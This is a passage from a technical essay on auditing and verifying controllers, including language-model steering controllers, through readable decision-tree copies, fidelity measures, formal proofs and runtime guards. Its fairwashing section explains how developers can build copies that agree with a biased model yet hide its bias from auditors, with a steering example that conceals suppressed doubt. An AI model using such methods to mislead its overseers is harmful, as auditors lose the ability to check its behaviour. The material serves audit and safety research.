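Because copies drift, a copied steering controller may also have lower fidelity on text the language model writes under the copy's steering than on text it writes under the original's. The score on the original's text is the relevant one for predicting the original, while the score on the copy's text helps show how the copy would behave if it replaced the original.

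### From one token to a whole answer

A high score per token can still mean a low chance of matching a whole answer. Let $p_t$ be the probability that the copy agrees with the original at token $t$, given that it has agreed at every earlier token. The probability that it agrees throughout an answer of $n$ tokens is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_n$$

If every $p_t$ is 0.99, this is $0.99^n$. CRL's HarmBench replies had at most 32 tokens, and its GSM8K answers could run to 1,024.

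| Agreement per token | Matches all of 32 tokens | Matches all of 1,024 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3% | practically never |
| 99% | 72% | 0.003% |
| 99.9% | 97% | 36% |
| 99.99% | 99.7% | 90% |

If the copy agreed with the original on 99% of tokens, only about one in 29,000 of the long answers would match from start to finish. For half of them to match, the copy would have to agree on about 99.93% of tokens.

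These figures assume that a disagreement is equally likely at every token, regardless of what came before. In practice, disagreements probably cluster. With the same average of 99% agreement per token, the copy could match as many as 99% of answers completely, whatever their length, if all the disagreements fall in the same few answers. If they are spread as widely as possible, it matches 68% of the 32-token answers and possibly none of the long ones.

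When a copy's errors cluster in a few answers, more of its whole answers match the original than if the same errors were spread out, but this can be worse for an auditor. A copy that is wrong on every token about one unusual topic might still agree with the original on 99% of tokens overall, and that topic might be the reason for the audit.

The calculation also counts every disagreement equally. The language model often writes the same word whichever feature the controller amplifies, so two different logs can go with the same answer. At a branch point, however, one different choice can change the rest of the answer. A direct test is to run the language model on the same prompt once with each controller, and record where the logs first differ and whether the answers differ.

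### A tree that outperformed its network

A study of electricity grids shows that a single copy can match the original's choices, results and reasons to very different degrees. A grid controller can relieve an overloaded line by changing the connections inside a substation, which sends power along other routes. Dmitruka and Freivalds (2026), in *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control*, trained a neural network with PPO to do this on a simulated grid with 14 substations, 20 lines and 219 possible actions. They recorded the network's choices when at least one line was above 85% of its limit, and fitted a 100-leaf decision tree to those choices.

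They then ran each controller on 100 new scenarios of up to three weeks.

| | Mean reward | Scenarios completed |
|---|---|---|
| No control | 1,821 | 3 |
| Neural network | 4,530 | 37 |
| Decision tree | 5,584 | 59 |

The tree scored 23% higher than the network it copied. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest this is because the network had not finished training and still chose its actions partly at random, whereas the tree always takes the same action in the same state. Making the network always take its top-ranked action would show how much of the gain comes from removing the randomness.

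The tree chose the network's top action in 78.3% of test states and one of its top three in 99.9%. Both figures are less impressive because the network was so repetitive. One leaf of the tree covers 89.6% of the samples and always chooses action 147. If that leaf covers the same share of test states, a policy that always chose action 147 would match the network at least 68% of the time. That is more than the 63.3% Dmitruka and Freivalds got from a random forest, which combined 100 trees with 190,628 nodes in total.

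The tree also seems to base its choices on different inputs from the network. Dmitruka and Freivalds scrambled the inputs one at a time to see which ones each policy relied on. The network depended mainly on how heavily the lines were loaded, and the tree mainly on which equipment was connected to which part of a substation. This test can mislead when inputs are correlated, but the questions at the top of the tree are also mostly about connections. Someone who read only the tree might expect the network to repeat an action whenever the same connections occurred, even if the loads were quite different.

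In one scenario, the tree lasted the full three weeks but briefly pushed the load on a power line above 1.2 times its limit. The simulator allows short overloads, and Dmitruka and Freivalds describe this one only as a reduced safety margin, but it could be dangerous on a real grid. They found it by plotting the load over time. The average reward and the agreement score would not have shown it.

### Fairwashing

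The mismatches so far are accidental, but a dishonest developer can create one on purpose. Aïvodji and colleagues call it fairwashing when a developer does this to make a biased model look fair. They imagine an audited company offering a readable copy as an explanation of its model.

Their method searches for short lists of if-then rules that minimise

$$(1-\beta) \times \text{disagreement} + \beta \times \text{unfairness} + \lambda K$$

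where $K$ is the number of rules, and $\beta$ and $\lambda$ set how much unfairness and length count. Unfairness here is the difference between two groups in how often they get the favourable prediction. The search returns many rule lists, and the company can pick the most convenient one.

Aïvodji and colleagues tried this on two random forests. One used US census data to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000, and the other predicted reoffending. They then ranked each model's inputs by importance.

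| | Income | Reoffending |
|---|---|---|
| Rule list's agreement with the original | 90.8% | 74.8% |
| Original's unfairness | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| Rule list's unfairness | 0.058 | 0.080 |
| Importance of the sensitive input in the original | gender, 2nd | race, 5th |
| Importance of the sensitive input in the rule list | gender, last | race, 13th |

The income list agrees with the original on nine in ten people, and an auditor reading it would conclude that gender hardly matters. Explaining one decision at a time made deception even easier. For every rejected woman in the income test, the search found a rule list that reproduced her rejection and was perfectly fair among people similar to her.

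A follow-up, *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing* (Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues, 2021), tested more models and four datasets. The misleading copies could cut unfairness by at least half while agreeing with the original more than 81% of the time on the hardest dataset and more than 90% on the others, about as often as copies not built to mislead. They agreed about as well on people the search had not used, so a fresh test set would not have exposed them.

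One defence, proposed by Aïvodji and colleagues, is to compute the range of unfairness among all copies with high fidelity. If the range is wide, a single fair-looking copy proves little. *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes another check, which compares fidelity across groups of people. According to the paper, large differences can suggest fairwashing, but any imperfect copy will show some differences, and no method can rule out fairwashing in general.

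The same trick would work with steering. Suppose a controller suppresses "expressions of doubt" whenever a prompt mentions the developer's own products. Such prompts are rare, so the developer could search for a tree that never tests for them and still matches the controller on almost all prompts. An honest developer could arrive at the same tree by keeping it short.

### How easily a person can follow a copy

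Even a copy that matches the original exactly helps only if people can work out what it will do, a property called simulatability. Testing this with volunteers is slow and expensive, so Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs*, measure it by computer. They use the time a policy takes to choose one action as a proxy for the effort of following it by hand, and its size in bytes as a proxy for the effort of reading it in full.

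Using a decision tree can take much less work than understanding all of it. A tree with ten levels and a thousand leaves takes at most ten comparisons to reach a decision, but a reader has to go through every branch to know everything it might do.

To compare policies fairly, the researchers first "unfold" each one into plain Python, writing out every multiplication and comparison. Otherwise a neural network benefits from fast built-in operations that a person working by hand doesn't have. Without unfolding, large and small policies of the same kind got nearly the same scores, contradicting earlier studies with people.

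In one study, researchers made about 40,000 copies of neural policies in the form of linear formulas, trees and small networks. The form that best balanced readability and reward varied by task. It was a small network on LunarLander and a tree on Pong. Making a policy more readable did not always lower its reward, and on Pong the copies had to be fairly simple to win at all.

The number of inputs was the best predictor of how readable a good copy would be. None of the copies solved Seaquest, whose state has 180 numbers. A steering controller that takes thousands of SAE features as inputs has far more inputs than anything in this study, although only a small fraction of the features are active at once.

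Run time and file size also don't reflect what the inputs mean. A tree that tests the 812th coordinate of the residual stream would score the same as one that tests "names of medicines". This problem affects some existing copies. The trees in *ReShap* test 16 unnamed features that a neural network extracts from the screen.

Studies with people measure different things. For INTERPRETER, Kohler and colleagues surveyed 19 AI experts on which of four kinds of policy seemed most interpretable to them. Qian and colleagues gave 50 people the harder task of working out by hand what a copied policy would do in a given state. They separately asked how much people trusted each agent after watching it play. It is sensible to measure these separately because a person can trust a policy without being able to predict it.

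In *Specifying and Interpreting Reinforcement Learning Policies through Simulatable Machine Learning* (2021), Tambwekar, Silva and colleagues asked 231 people to predict an agent's actions from different descriptions of its policy. Decision trees led to the most accurate predictions overall, but people preferred text, and those with little computing experience predicted better from one of the text versions. So the people who have to approve a controller may need a different format from the engineers who build it.

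An auditor's reading errors add to the copy's own errors. If a tree agrees with the original 90% of the time and an auditor follows the tree correctly 90% of the time, the auditor will predict the original correctly in about 81% of cases, not counting misreadings that happen to give the right answer.

### Whether to copy at all

Rudin concludes that people should stop explaining opaque models in high-stakes settings and build readable ones instead. "Explanations must be wrong," Rudin writes, because a perfect one would make the original unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the original 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and the reader can't tell when. People also have two models to debug instead of one.

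Rudin argues that choosing a readable model, as recommended here, usually sacrifices little accuracy when the data have meaningful, well-organised features. A list of three rules about age and past crimes predicts reoffending as well as COMPAS, which needs more than 130 inputs. If people mistype 1% of those inputs, more than half of the forms will contain at least one error, because small chances of error add up over many entries, as they do when matching long answers.

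One reply is to deploy the copy instead of the network. If the power-grid tree ran the grid, nobody would need to know whether it agreed with the network. Anyone who does this largely accepts Rudin's point, since the system in use is then a readable model and the network was only a tool for training it. The copy would still need its own safety tests, as the overload shows, and it may perform much worse than the network on harder tasks.

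In *Interpretable Local Tree Surrogate Policies*, Mern, Krishnan and colleagues (2022) keep the original running but restrict it to a readable tree of plans. They build the tree by simulating many possible futures from the current state and grouping the original's actions. At each step, the original may choose only among the actions that the tree lists next, so a person who has read the tree knows that the system will stay on one of its branches. Each tree covers only one starting state and a limited number of steps. For steering, that would mean running the language model many times to build a tree for each prompt.

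Another reply is that a copy can be useful without being entirely right, as long as people treat it as a source of hypotheses. In *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017) make the stronger claim that a tree "mirrors the computation" of the original if it approximates the original well. Rudin's reoffending example contradicts this. But one of Bastani and colleagues' trees pointed to a causal problem in a model, which a physician confirmed, and that finding doesn't depend on the stronger claim.

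*In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) built a procedure on this idea. It extracted trees from models that detect attacks on computer networks and found that the models relied on a shortcut, a field in each data packet that limits how far the packet can travel. The team collected new data to remove the shortcut, retrained the models and extracted new trees. After two such rounds, the trees showed no obvious shortcuts. Similarly, a tree suggested that the Pong agents were following the wrong paddle, and an experiment on the original agents confirmed it.

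An explanation that gets the mechanism wrong can still lead to correct predictions. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) trained 270 models on strings of brackets and found internal patterns that predicted which rule a model would follow on new kinds of string, even when the model did not rely on those patterns. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024), a direct reply to Rudin, argues that human experts also explain their judgements imperfectly, and that it is more sensible to test and improve such explanations than to abandon them.

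The two sides disagree less than it seems, because much depends on whether the opaque model has to stay in use. For steering, that varies by task. On HarmBench, a simple rule did nearly as well as CRL's network, so Rudin's advice seems right there. On the ambiguous BBQ questions, only the network helped. A developer who wants that improvement has a reason to keep the network, and an auditor can then use a readable copy of it, provided they check what they find in the copy against the network.

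## What can be proved about a controller

Testing a controller covers only the states someone tried. Verification is a mathematical proof that a policy has a given property for every state in a given set, including untested states. Bastani and colleagues designed VIPER for such proofs.

A property of a controller can be open-loop, meaning it concerns only the controller's choices, such as never moving a given lever, or closed-loop, meaning it concerns what happens when the controller and the system it acts on run together. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025) gives the closed-loop example of a controller that has to keep a car at a safe distance over a period of time. Closed-loop properties are usually what people care about, but they are harder to prove because the proof has to cover the car's behavior as well as the controller's.

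### Pong as a formula

Bastani and colleagues proved a closed-loop property of a simplified Pong. A wall replaces the opponent, the player's paddle slides along the bottom of the screen, and the game ends if the ball reaches the bottom where the paddle isn't. Five numbers describe the state: two for the ball's position, two for its velocity and one for the paddle. VIPER's 31-node tree controls the paddle.

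"The paddle never misses" can be written as a formula because the game and the tree are both piecewise linear. Between bounces, each step adds the ball's velocity to its position, and a bounce only reverses one component of the velocity. The tree divides the states into boxes and moves the paddle in a fixed way within each box. Each step therefore follows one of a finite list of linear rules, and linear inequalities determine which rule applies.

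A game can go on forever, but the formula has to be finite. The screen is 20 units high and the ball moves vertically by at least 1 unit per step, so a trip down and back up takes at most 40 steps. If every ball that falls from the top half is rising again within 40 steps, the paddle must have hit it. The ball then bounces off the ceiling and falls from the top half again, so the same argument covers the next round and every later one. The formula is

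$$(D_0 \wedge \phi_1 \wedge \dots \wedge \phi_{40}) \;\Rightarrow\; (U_1 \vee \dots \vee U_{40})$$

where $D_0$ means that the ball starts in the top half and is falling, $\phi_t$ means that step $t$ follows the rules of the game and the tree, and $U_t$ means that the ball is rising at step $t$.

A solver called Z3 then searches for numbers that make the formula false. If it finds some, they describe a game in which the paddle misses. If it shows that no such numbers exist, the property holds for every start.

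In a smaller invented example, a ball falls straight down at position $x$ and lands in three steps. The paddle's centre starts at $p$, it moves one unit per step towards the ball, and it covers just under 4 units on each side. It stops too far left to catch the ball if $x - p - 3 \ge 4$, or $x - p \ge 7$. The solver can find a counterexample, such as $x = 20$ and $p = 10$. If the ball always starts within 6 units of the paddle, $x - p \le 6$ must also hold. No numbers satisfy both inequalities, so the paddle never misses on that side.

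For the real tree, Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found that they could fix this either by adding a question at the top of the tree that leads to a safer action in that region or by lengthening the paddle from 8 units to 9. With either fix, Z3 proved in just under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

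### Cart-pole and robustness

For cart-pole, Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that a three-node tree keeps the pole up for the first ten steps from any start close to upright. The proof uses a linear approximation of the physics that is accurate only while the pole is nearly upright.

A stronger property is stability, which means that the system settles at its goal. To prove it, researchers find a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that is zero at the goal, positive everywhere else, and always falling while the controller runs. Neither the original network nor the tree copied from it was stable, because the reward depended only on keeping the pole above a certain height. Bastani and colleagues then copied a tree from a classical controller instead. They proved in 3.9 seconds that the system settles if each of its four state variables starts within 0.03 of zero.

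Proving that the tree never loses at Atari Pong would require formulas for how the game moves, which weren't available. An open-loop property called robustness could still be checked. It measures how far the numbers in a state can change before the tree might choose a different action. The check took under 3 seconds per state for the 769-node tree. For a neural policy on the same game, a leading verifier of the time took between 12 and 649 seconds on four states and didn't finish a fifth within an hour.

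### Longer proofs for trees

Ten steps is a short time to balance a pole. *VESPA* (König, Marton and colleagues, 2026) extends such proofs by following whole sets of states. It starts with a box that contains every possible starting state. The tree's tests divide the box into pieces, each with a single action, and the method uses the physics to compute where each piece moves next. It then checks whether any piece has left the safe region, and repeats. Because it slightly overestimates the size of each piece, a "safe" result is a proof, but an "unsafe" result can be a false alarm.

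Six cart-pole policies with near-perfect scores, including three trees made with VIPER, all passed the ten-step check. The method could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps, and for one it got only as far as step 27. One of the VIPER trees dropped the pole or left the track from 12 of 100 million sampled starts. A test of 1,000 games would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of including such a start.

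VESPA also uses the failures for training. It traces each unsafe piece a few steps back and trains the tree further from there. On cart-pole, this raised the average number of provably safe steps from 63.8 to at least 92.7, compared with 85.2 when the extra training used only ordinary starts. The average score fell from 496 to 423 out of 500. On MountainCar, 53 of 60 runs ended with a proof that the car reaches the top of the hill within 200 steps from every permitted start, compared with 46 of 60 when training did not use the failures.

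No cart-pole run reached a proof for all 200 steps, and most stopped because the verifier ran out of memory. This happened even though the cart-pole state has only four numbers and its physics can be written in a few lines.

### A team of drones

In *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, Farooq and Iqbal (2026) tried a harder system, in which drones on a 20-by-20 grid exchange messages and cooperate to capture three targets. They copied each drone's network into a decision tree with about 1,800 questions. The trees matched 78.2% of the networks' choices when given the raw observations, and 97.9% when given 50 hand-designed features, such as the distance to the nearest target.

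Farooq and Iqbal then used PRISM, a program that calculates exact probabilities in a model with random events, to check the trees against 18 properties. The trees met 16 of them, including all five safety limits. To see whether the results also held for the networks, they ran 10,000 simulated episodes with the networks in control. These are some of the results for five drones.

| Property | Requirement | Trees, calculated | Networks, simulated |
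|---|---|---|---|
| Any two drones collide | at most 1% | 0.3% | 0.2% |
| A drone crosses the boundary | at most 5% | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| Drones always keep their distance | at least 95% | 97.2% | 97.8% |
| The team captures all three targets | at least 50% | 43.8% | 48.2% |

The calculated figures are exact only for the model, which simplifies the team. PRISM can't handle all the drones at once, so Farooq and Iqbal checked them two at a time and treated the others as random movers, with probabilities estimated from recorded flights. They then added up the collision risks of all the pairs. Seven drones make 21 pairs, so an error of up to 0.08 percentage points in each could add up to 1.68 points. That alone would exceed the 1% limit, although Farooq and Iqbal write that the total would still be well below it. The simulations are therefore better evidence of safety here than the calculation.

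### From the copy to the network

A proof about a copy does not cover the network it came from, which may do something dangerous in a state where the copy behaves well. The copy can also fail where the network does not. When Bastani and colleagues ran the original Pong network from the starting position where its tree copy had missed the ball, the network did not miss. They add that they can't know whether the network has other failures of its own.

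One can try to carry the proof over by allowing for disagreements. If the copy disagrees with the network on a share $\varepsilon$ of choices, then over $H$ steps the chance of at least one disagreement is at most $H\varepsilon$. Farooq and Iqbal use this to bound the network's risk of a bad outcome:

$$p_{\text{network}} \le p_{\text{copy}} + H\varepsilon$$

For the drones, $p_{\text{copy}}$ is 0.003, $H$ is 200 and $\varepsilon$ is 0.021, so the bound is about 4.2. Since a probability can't exceed 1, the bound gives no information about the collision risk, as the paper acknowledges. To guarantee a risk below 1%, the copy could differ from the original on at most one choice in about 28,600. Small differences compound over many choices, which also makes long answers hard to match.

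The simulated results are much closer than the bound guarantees because the bound assumes that any disagreement could cause a crash. Only 7% of the disagreements occurred when another drone was within two cells, while 68% occurred in crowded areas, where communication was most complex. This explains why the safety results carried over better than the results for capturing targets, but the pattern was observed only in the simulated flights and doesn't prove anything about other flights.

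### Verifying the network itself

The transfer problem disappears if one can verify the network directly, and the tools for this have improved greatly since VIPER. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, with 1,982 proofs and 1,182 counterexamples. The runner-up settled 3,108, and its developers built it in two months, mostly by having Claude write the code.

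Most of these verification problems are local, typically checking whether a classifier keeps its answer when every pixel of one particular image changes slightly. Local problems can involve large networks, including one with 138 million weights. Problems that cover a controller's entire state space use much smaller systems. In one set, the state has two to six numbers and the networks have a few thousand weights. Each of these networks also contains the physics of the system being controlled, so the problems are closed-loop.

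An open-loop result can also be one step in a closed-loop proof. *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) uses results about the network alone to help prove that the whole controlled system is safe.

A proof also depends on the correctness of the program that produced it. Eight of the 13 tools in the 2026 competition gave at least one wrong answer or failed to supply a required counterexample, and the winner did so once. Ladner and colleagues say a long-term goal is for tools to output proofs that other programs can check.

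### Deploying the copy

If nobody can verify the network, the simplest remedy is to run the verified copy instead. Every proof and every repair, such as the extra question in the Pong tree, then applies to the system in use.

Replacing a neural controller with a program that can be proved safe can worsen performance. In *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning*, Zhu, Magill and colleagues (2019) copied neural controllers into short programs that they could prove safe. In a self-driving task, the program alone took an average of 513.6 steps to settle, compared with 145.9 for the network with a safety guard.

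### Bounding the disagreement

Another remedy is to prove that the copy and the network never differ by more than a stated amount, then show that the system stays safe despite any difference of that size. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) divides the states into small regions and fits a linear rule to the network in each. One of the problem sets in the 2026 competition comes from this work. For a network $f$ that steers a taxiing aircraft, the tools have to prove that

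$$Ax + b + \ell \;\le\; f(x) \;\le\; Ax + b + u$$

for every state $x$ in a region, where $Ax + b$ is the linear rule and $\ell$ and $u$ are the margins.

This guarantee holds at every point in the region, whereas a fidelity score is only an average. But the number of regions grows very quickly with the number of inputs. The aircraft network has four inputs, so cutting each into ten intervals gives 10,000 regions. Cutting each of the 2,304 numbers in Gemma 2 2B's residual stream into just two intervals would give far too many regions to check. The method is also better suited to controllers whose output varies smoothly. CRL picks one feature out of thousands, so when two features have nearly equal scores, a tiny difference between the copy and the network can change which one it picks.

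If a copy of a controller is exact, there is no need to bound how much the two disagree. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) presents a way to convert networks into equivalent decision trees. The size of these trees grows only polynomially with the width of the widest hidden layer, while trees from earlier methods could grow exponentially. Such a tree can make a proof easier to find.

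### A verified program as a guard

Zhu and colleagues keep the network in control and let the verified program override it when necessary. First they find a function $E$ of the state, called a barrier, that satisfies three conditions:

- $E(s) > 0$ in every unsafe state.
- $E(s) \le 0$ in every starting state.
- $E$ never increases from one step to the next while the program is in control.

Together, these prove that the program can never reach an unsafe state, because $E$ starts at or below zero and would have to rise above zero first.

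At each step, the guard predicts the state that the network's action would lead to. If $E$ would still be at or below zero there, the guard allows the action. Otherwise it uses the program's action, which is certain to keep $E$ from rising. The network's action can therefore differ from the program's by any amount, as long as it keeps the system inside the safe region.

In one test, a pendulum had to stay within 23 degrees of upright for 5,000 steps. The network failed in 60 of 1,000 runs without the guard and in none with it. The guard intervened only 65 times in 5 million steps. It prevented every failure in all the tasks listed in the table.

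| Task | Failures, network alone | Times the guard stepped in | Extra running time | Steps to settle, guarded network | Steps to settle, program alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 60 | 65 | 9.7% | 44.2 | 58.6 |
| Cart-pole | 47 | 1,799 | 5.6% | 681.3 | 1,912.6 |
| Self-driving | 61 | 236 | 4.7% | 145.9 | 513.6 |
| Eight cars in a line | 40 | 1,080 | 6.1% | 38.5 | 55.4 |
| Oscillator | 371 | 93,703 | 21.3% | 693.5 | 1,135.3 |

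The guard needs extra computation and sometimes steps in unnecessarily. In the oscillator task, about a quarter of its interventions did not prevent an unsafe decision. The larger drawback is that someone has to supply a model of the system, both to find the barrier and to predict the next state, and the proof may not hold if that model is wrong.

Later research relaxes some of these demands. *Synthesizing Efficient and Permissive Programmatic Runtime Shields for Neural Policies* (2024) looks for guard programs that run quickly and interfere less. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026) studies guards that keep the probability of harm within a limit instead of ruling harm out, and *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) allows for uncertainty in the model of how the system responds. All three methods still need such a model.

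### Open-loop properties of a steering controller

Open-loop properties of a steering controller are feasible to prove because they don't involve the language model's response. For example, an auditor might want to prove that a controller never steers certain features, never exceeds a given strength, or never amplifies one feature while another is active.

If the controller is a decision tree, one can check these properties leaf by leaf. In the small tree from the beginning, one leaf moves nothing, one amplifies "expressions of doubt" by 3, and one suppresses "numbered lists" by 2. No leaf moves any other lever, and no push is larger than 3, so the first two kinds of property take a few seconds to prove by hand.

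Suppose the third property is that the tree never amplifies doubt while "numbered lists" is active. Only one leaf amplifies doubt, and the tree reaches it when medicines is above 1.0 and doubt is at most 0.5, whatever the value of numbered lists. A text with medicines at 2, doubt at 0 and numbered lists at 1 is therefore a counterexample. Adding one question above that leaf repairs the tree, as with Pong. A counterexample can be a false alarm, because some combinations of feature values may never occur in practice. A proof still holds in practice, because it covers every combination, including those that do occur.

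FSRL's adapter is simple enough to verify without a copy. Its push $v_i$ on lever $i$ is $z_i = w_i \cdot x + b_i$, shrunk towards zero by the threshold $\tau_i$. Suppose that the activation's length $\|x\|$ is at most $R$. A dot product can't exceed the product of the two lengths, so

$$|z_i| \;\le\; |w_i \cdot x| + |b_i| \;\le\; \|w_i\|\,\|x\| + |b_i| \;\le\; R\,\|w_i\| + |b_i|$$

Subtracting the threshold gives a cap on the push:

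$$|v_i| \;\le\; \max\big(R\,\|w_i\| + |b_i| - \tau_i,\; 0\big)$$

The feature's actual change can't be larger than this, because stopping activations at zero can only make a push smaller. Here are three levers with invented numbers and $R = 200$.

| Lever | $\lVert w_i\rVert$ | $\lvert b_i\rvert$ | $\tau_i$ | Calculation | Largest possible push |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.004 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.8 + 0.02 − 0.1 | 0.72 |
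| B | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.2 + 0.01 − 0.1 | 0.11 |
| C | 0.0003 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 0.06 + 0.02 − 0.1 = −0.02 | 0 |

No text can move lever C if the activation's length is at most 200. A developer can make sure lever C never moves by having the controller do nothing when the length is greater. A computer could calculate the caps for all 65,536 levers in seconds.

A push reaches its cap only if the activation has length $R$ and points exactly along or against $w_i$. The language model may never produce such an activation, so the real pushes could be much smaller. Adding the caps together would overstate the pushes even more, because one activation can't point along every row at once.

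One can also prove some conditional properties of FSRL. An SAE feature is active when a linear function of $x$ passes a threshold. Let $g$ be that function's direction, scaled to length 1, and suppose that the feature is active when $g \cdot x \ge t$. Let $\theta$ be the angle between $g$ and the lever's row $w_i$. If $w_i$ points away from $g$, the largest value that $z_i$ can take while the feature is active is

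$$\|w_i\|\left(t\cos\theta + \sqrt{R^2 - t^2}\,\sin\theta\right) + b_i$$

Take lever A with $b_i = 0.02$ and $t = 50$. If $\cos\theta = -0.95$, the result is about 0.07, which is below the threshold of 0.1, so the adapter never amplifies lever A while that feature is active. If $\cos\theta = -0.5$, the result is about 0.59, which is above the threshold, so we can't prove this. In a space with thousands of dimensions, most pairs of directions are nearly perpendicular, so few conditional properties would hold this strictly unless training aimed for them.

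CRL steers at a fixed strength, so the cap on its strength needs no proof. Conditional properties are harder to prove because the controller has a hidden layer. In Cho and colleagues' setup, the trained policy always picks the top-scoring feature. Proving that it never picks feature $i$ while feature $j$ is active therefore requires showing that, whenever $j$ is active, some permitted feature outscores $i$. Modern verifiers can handle tanh, and the colour-image problems in the competition have 3,072 inputs, more than CRL's 2,304. It therefore seems feasible to prove such a property for small changes around one recorded activation, but proving it for every activation up to length $R$ would be far harder.

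A guard can enforce all of these properties on any controller without a proof about the network, so only the guard's few lines of code need checking. It blocks forbidden levers, cuts oversized pushes down to the permitted size, and cancels a push when its condition isn't met. An open-loop property depends only on the current state and the chosen action, so this guard, unlike Zhu and colleagues', doesn't have to predict the next state.

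The harder part is choosing the right property. Blocking a lever doesn't stop the controller from moving the stream in that lever's direction. Suppose that three permitted features each overlap with a forbidden one by 0.3 and the controller pushes each by 2. Together they move the stream by 3 × 0.3 × 2 = 1.8 along the forbidden direction. It is safer to limit the total push. If $p$ is the sum of all the pushes and $d$ is the forbidden direction, scaled to length 1, the guard can replace $p$ with

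$$p' = p - (p \cdot d)\,d$$

which has no component along $d$. The later layers can still combine the remaining pushes in ways that produce the unwanted behaviour, and no open-loop property covers that.

### Why the steered text is out of reach

A developer would most want to prove a closed-loop property, such as "the steered model never gives harmful advice". The Pong proof relied on formulas for how the ball moves and what counts as a miss, and steering has no usable equivalent of either.

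The controller acts on a language model instead of a physical system. The model has an exact formula, but Gemma 2 2B has 26 layers and about 2.6 billion weights. The image transformers in one of the competition's problem sets have two or three layers and at most 76,000 weights, because their designers shrank them to make verification possible. Those problems also involve only tiny changes to one image and a single pass through the network, whereas a 400-token reply takes 400 passes, each of which depends on the tokens chosen before it.

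One can still get guarantees for individual cases without a usable model of the system. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina) finds the best small decision tree for a system that can be run but not inspected. The method tries every tree up to a given size, skipping those that would behave the same as one already tried. The system must be deterministic, and the guarantee covers only the starting states that were run. CRL is also deterministic when the language model always writes its most likely token, so one run shows what happens on a given prompt. But Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, which gives more than $10^{54}$ possible ten-token prompts.

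The word "harmful" has no formula either. A classifier's verdict could be used instead, but the proof would then be about the classifier. Another of the competition's problem sets shows how far this approach currently goes. It takes a sentence, generates rewordings, turns them into vectors of 30 numbers, and draws a box around them. The tools then have to prove that a small network classifies every point in the box the same way. A rewording that nobody generated may fall outside the box, where the proof doesn't apply.

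Some properties of text are easy to define, such as a reply never containing a particular phone number. A filter on the output can enforce these without any proof about the controller or the language model.

A guard like Zhu and colleagues' would need a barrier that separates safe conversations from unsafe ones, and nobody knows how to write one. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) points out that in AI research a "supervisor" is often just another model that criticises the output, whereas in robotics it would be a controller with a safety proof. The guard would also need a fallback that is certain to be safe. Switching off the steering isn't, because the unsteered LLaMA 3.1 8B complied with almost every harmful request.

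## Auditing a steering controller with a readable copy

Nobody appears to have published an attempt to copy a steering controller into a decision tree or program, so the audit described here is only a proposal. It is meant for a controller like CRL, which amplifies one feature per token. The auditor has access to the controller, the language model and the SAE, and wants to know when the controller amplifies each feature.

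The closest precedent is the power-grid controller. On heavily loaded grids, its network used 149 different actions, but two dominated. Dmitruka and Freivalds counted about 2,700 uses of one and 1,540 of the other. They think this helps explain why a tree with 100 leaves was enough, since it mostly had to select when to apply a few recurring actions. A steering controller that relies on few actions might be suited to a readable copy for the same reason.

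### Choosing the tests

The tree should test properties a reader can understand, such as how active an SAE feature is, what the last token was, or how far the reply has progressed. The controller receives only an activation vector, which reflects the token and its position. A test on the token therefore describes a pattern in the controller's behaviour, but the network may not compute anything like that test.

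A copy of CRL also has to account for which features the mask currently permits, so the tree needs tests such as whether a feature has been active yet in the reply. The auditor should take the mask from the code rather than the paper. Cho and colleagues describe the mask as excluding features, but their formula multiplies an excluded feature's score by zero. If implemented as written, it would select an excluded feature whenever every permitted feature had a negative score.

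A readable copy that tests SAE features misses any information the controller uses from the part of the activation that the SAE doesn't capture. The auditor can estimate this loss before building a tree by running the controller on each recorded activation $x$ and again on the SAE's reconstruction $\hat{x}$. If the controller usually picks the same lever for both, the missing part has little effect on its choices. If many choices change, the result is harder to interpret, because the controller wasn't trained on reconstructions and may behave differently on them for that reason alone.

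Another check is to train a large neural network to predict the controller's choice from the readable inputs alone. Suppose it gets 85% right, while a 50-leaf tree gets 70%. The 15-point gap comes from the tree's small size, and a bigger tree might close it. The remaining 15% probably depends on information the readable inputs lack, which no tree using those inputs can recover.

With 16,384 features to choose from, the auditor needs a shortlist. One way is to remove each active feature from the activation in turn and measure how much the gap between the controller's two highest scores changes. If 70 features are active, this takes 70 passes through a two-layer network, which requires little compute. The auditor then lists the features whose removal often changes the gap.

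An input that combines several measurements can replace many separate tests in a decision tree. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026) use a tree to copy a network that balances a pole. Whether the pole is about to fall depends on its angle and speed together, but an ordinary tree tests one number at a time, so they added an input equal to the angle plus a multiple of the angular velocity. A tree at most seven levels deep then kept the pole up for all 1,000 steps in each of 50 runs. For steering, a similar input might be the sum of several features about medicine, in case the SAE has split the topic among them.

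### What makes a feature active

A test like "is 'web addresses' active?" is only as clear as the feature's label. In *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025) look for rules that determine when a feature is active. They study attention heads in GPT-2, a small model. These heads are the parts of a transformer that move information from earlier tokens to later ones.

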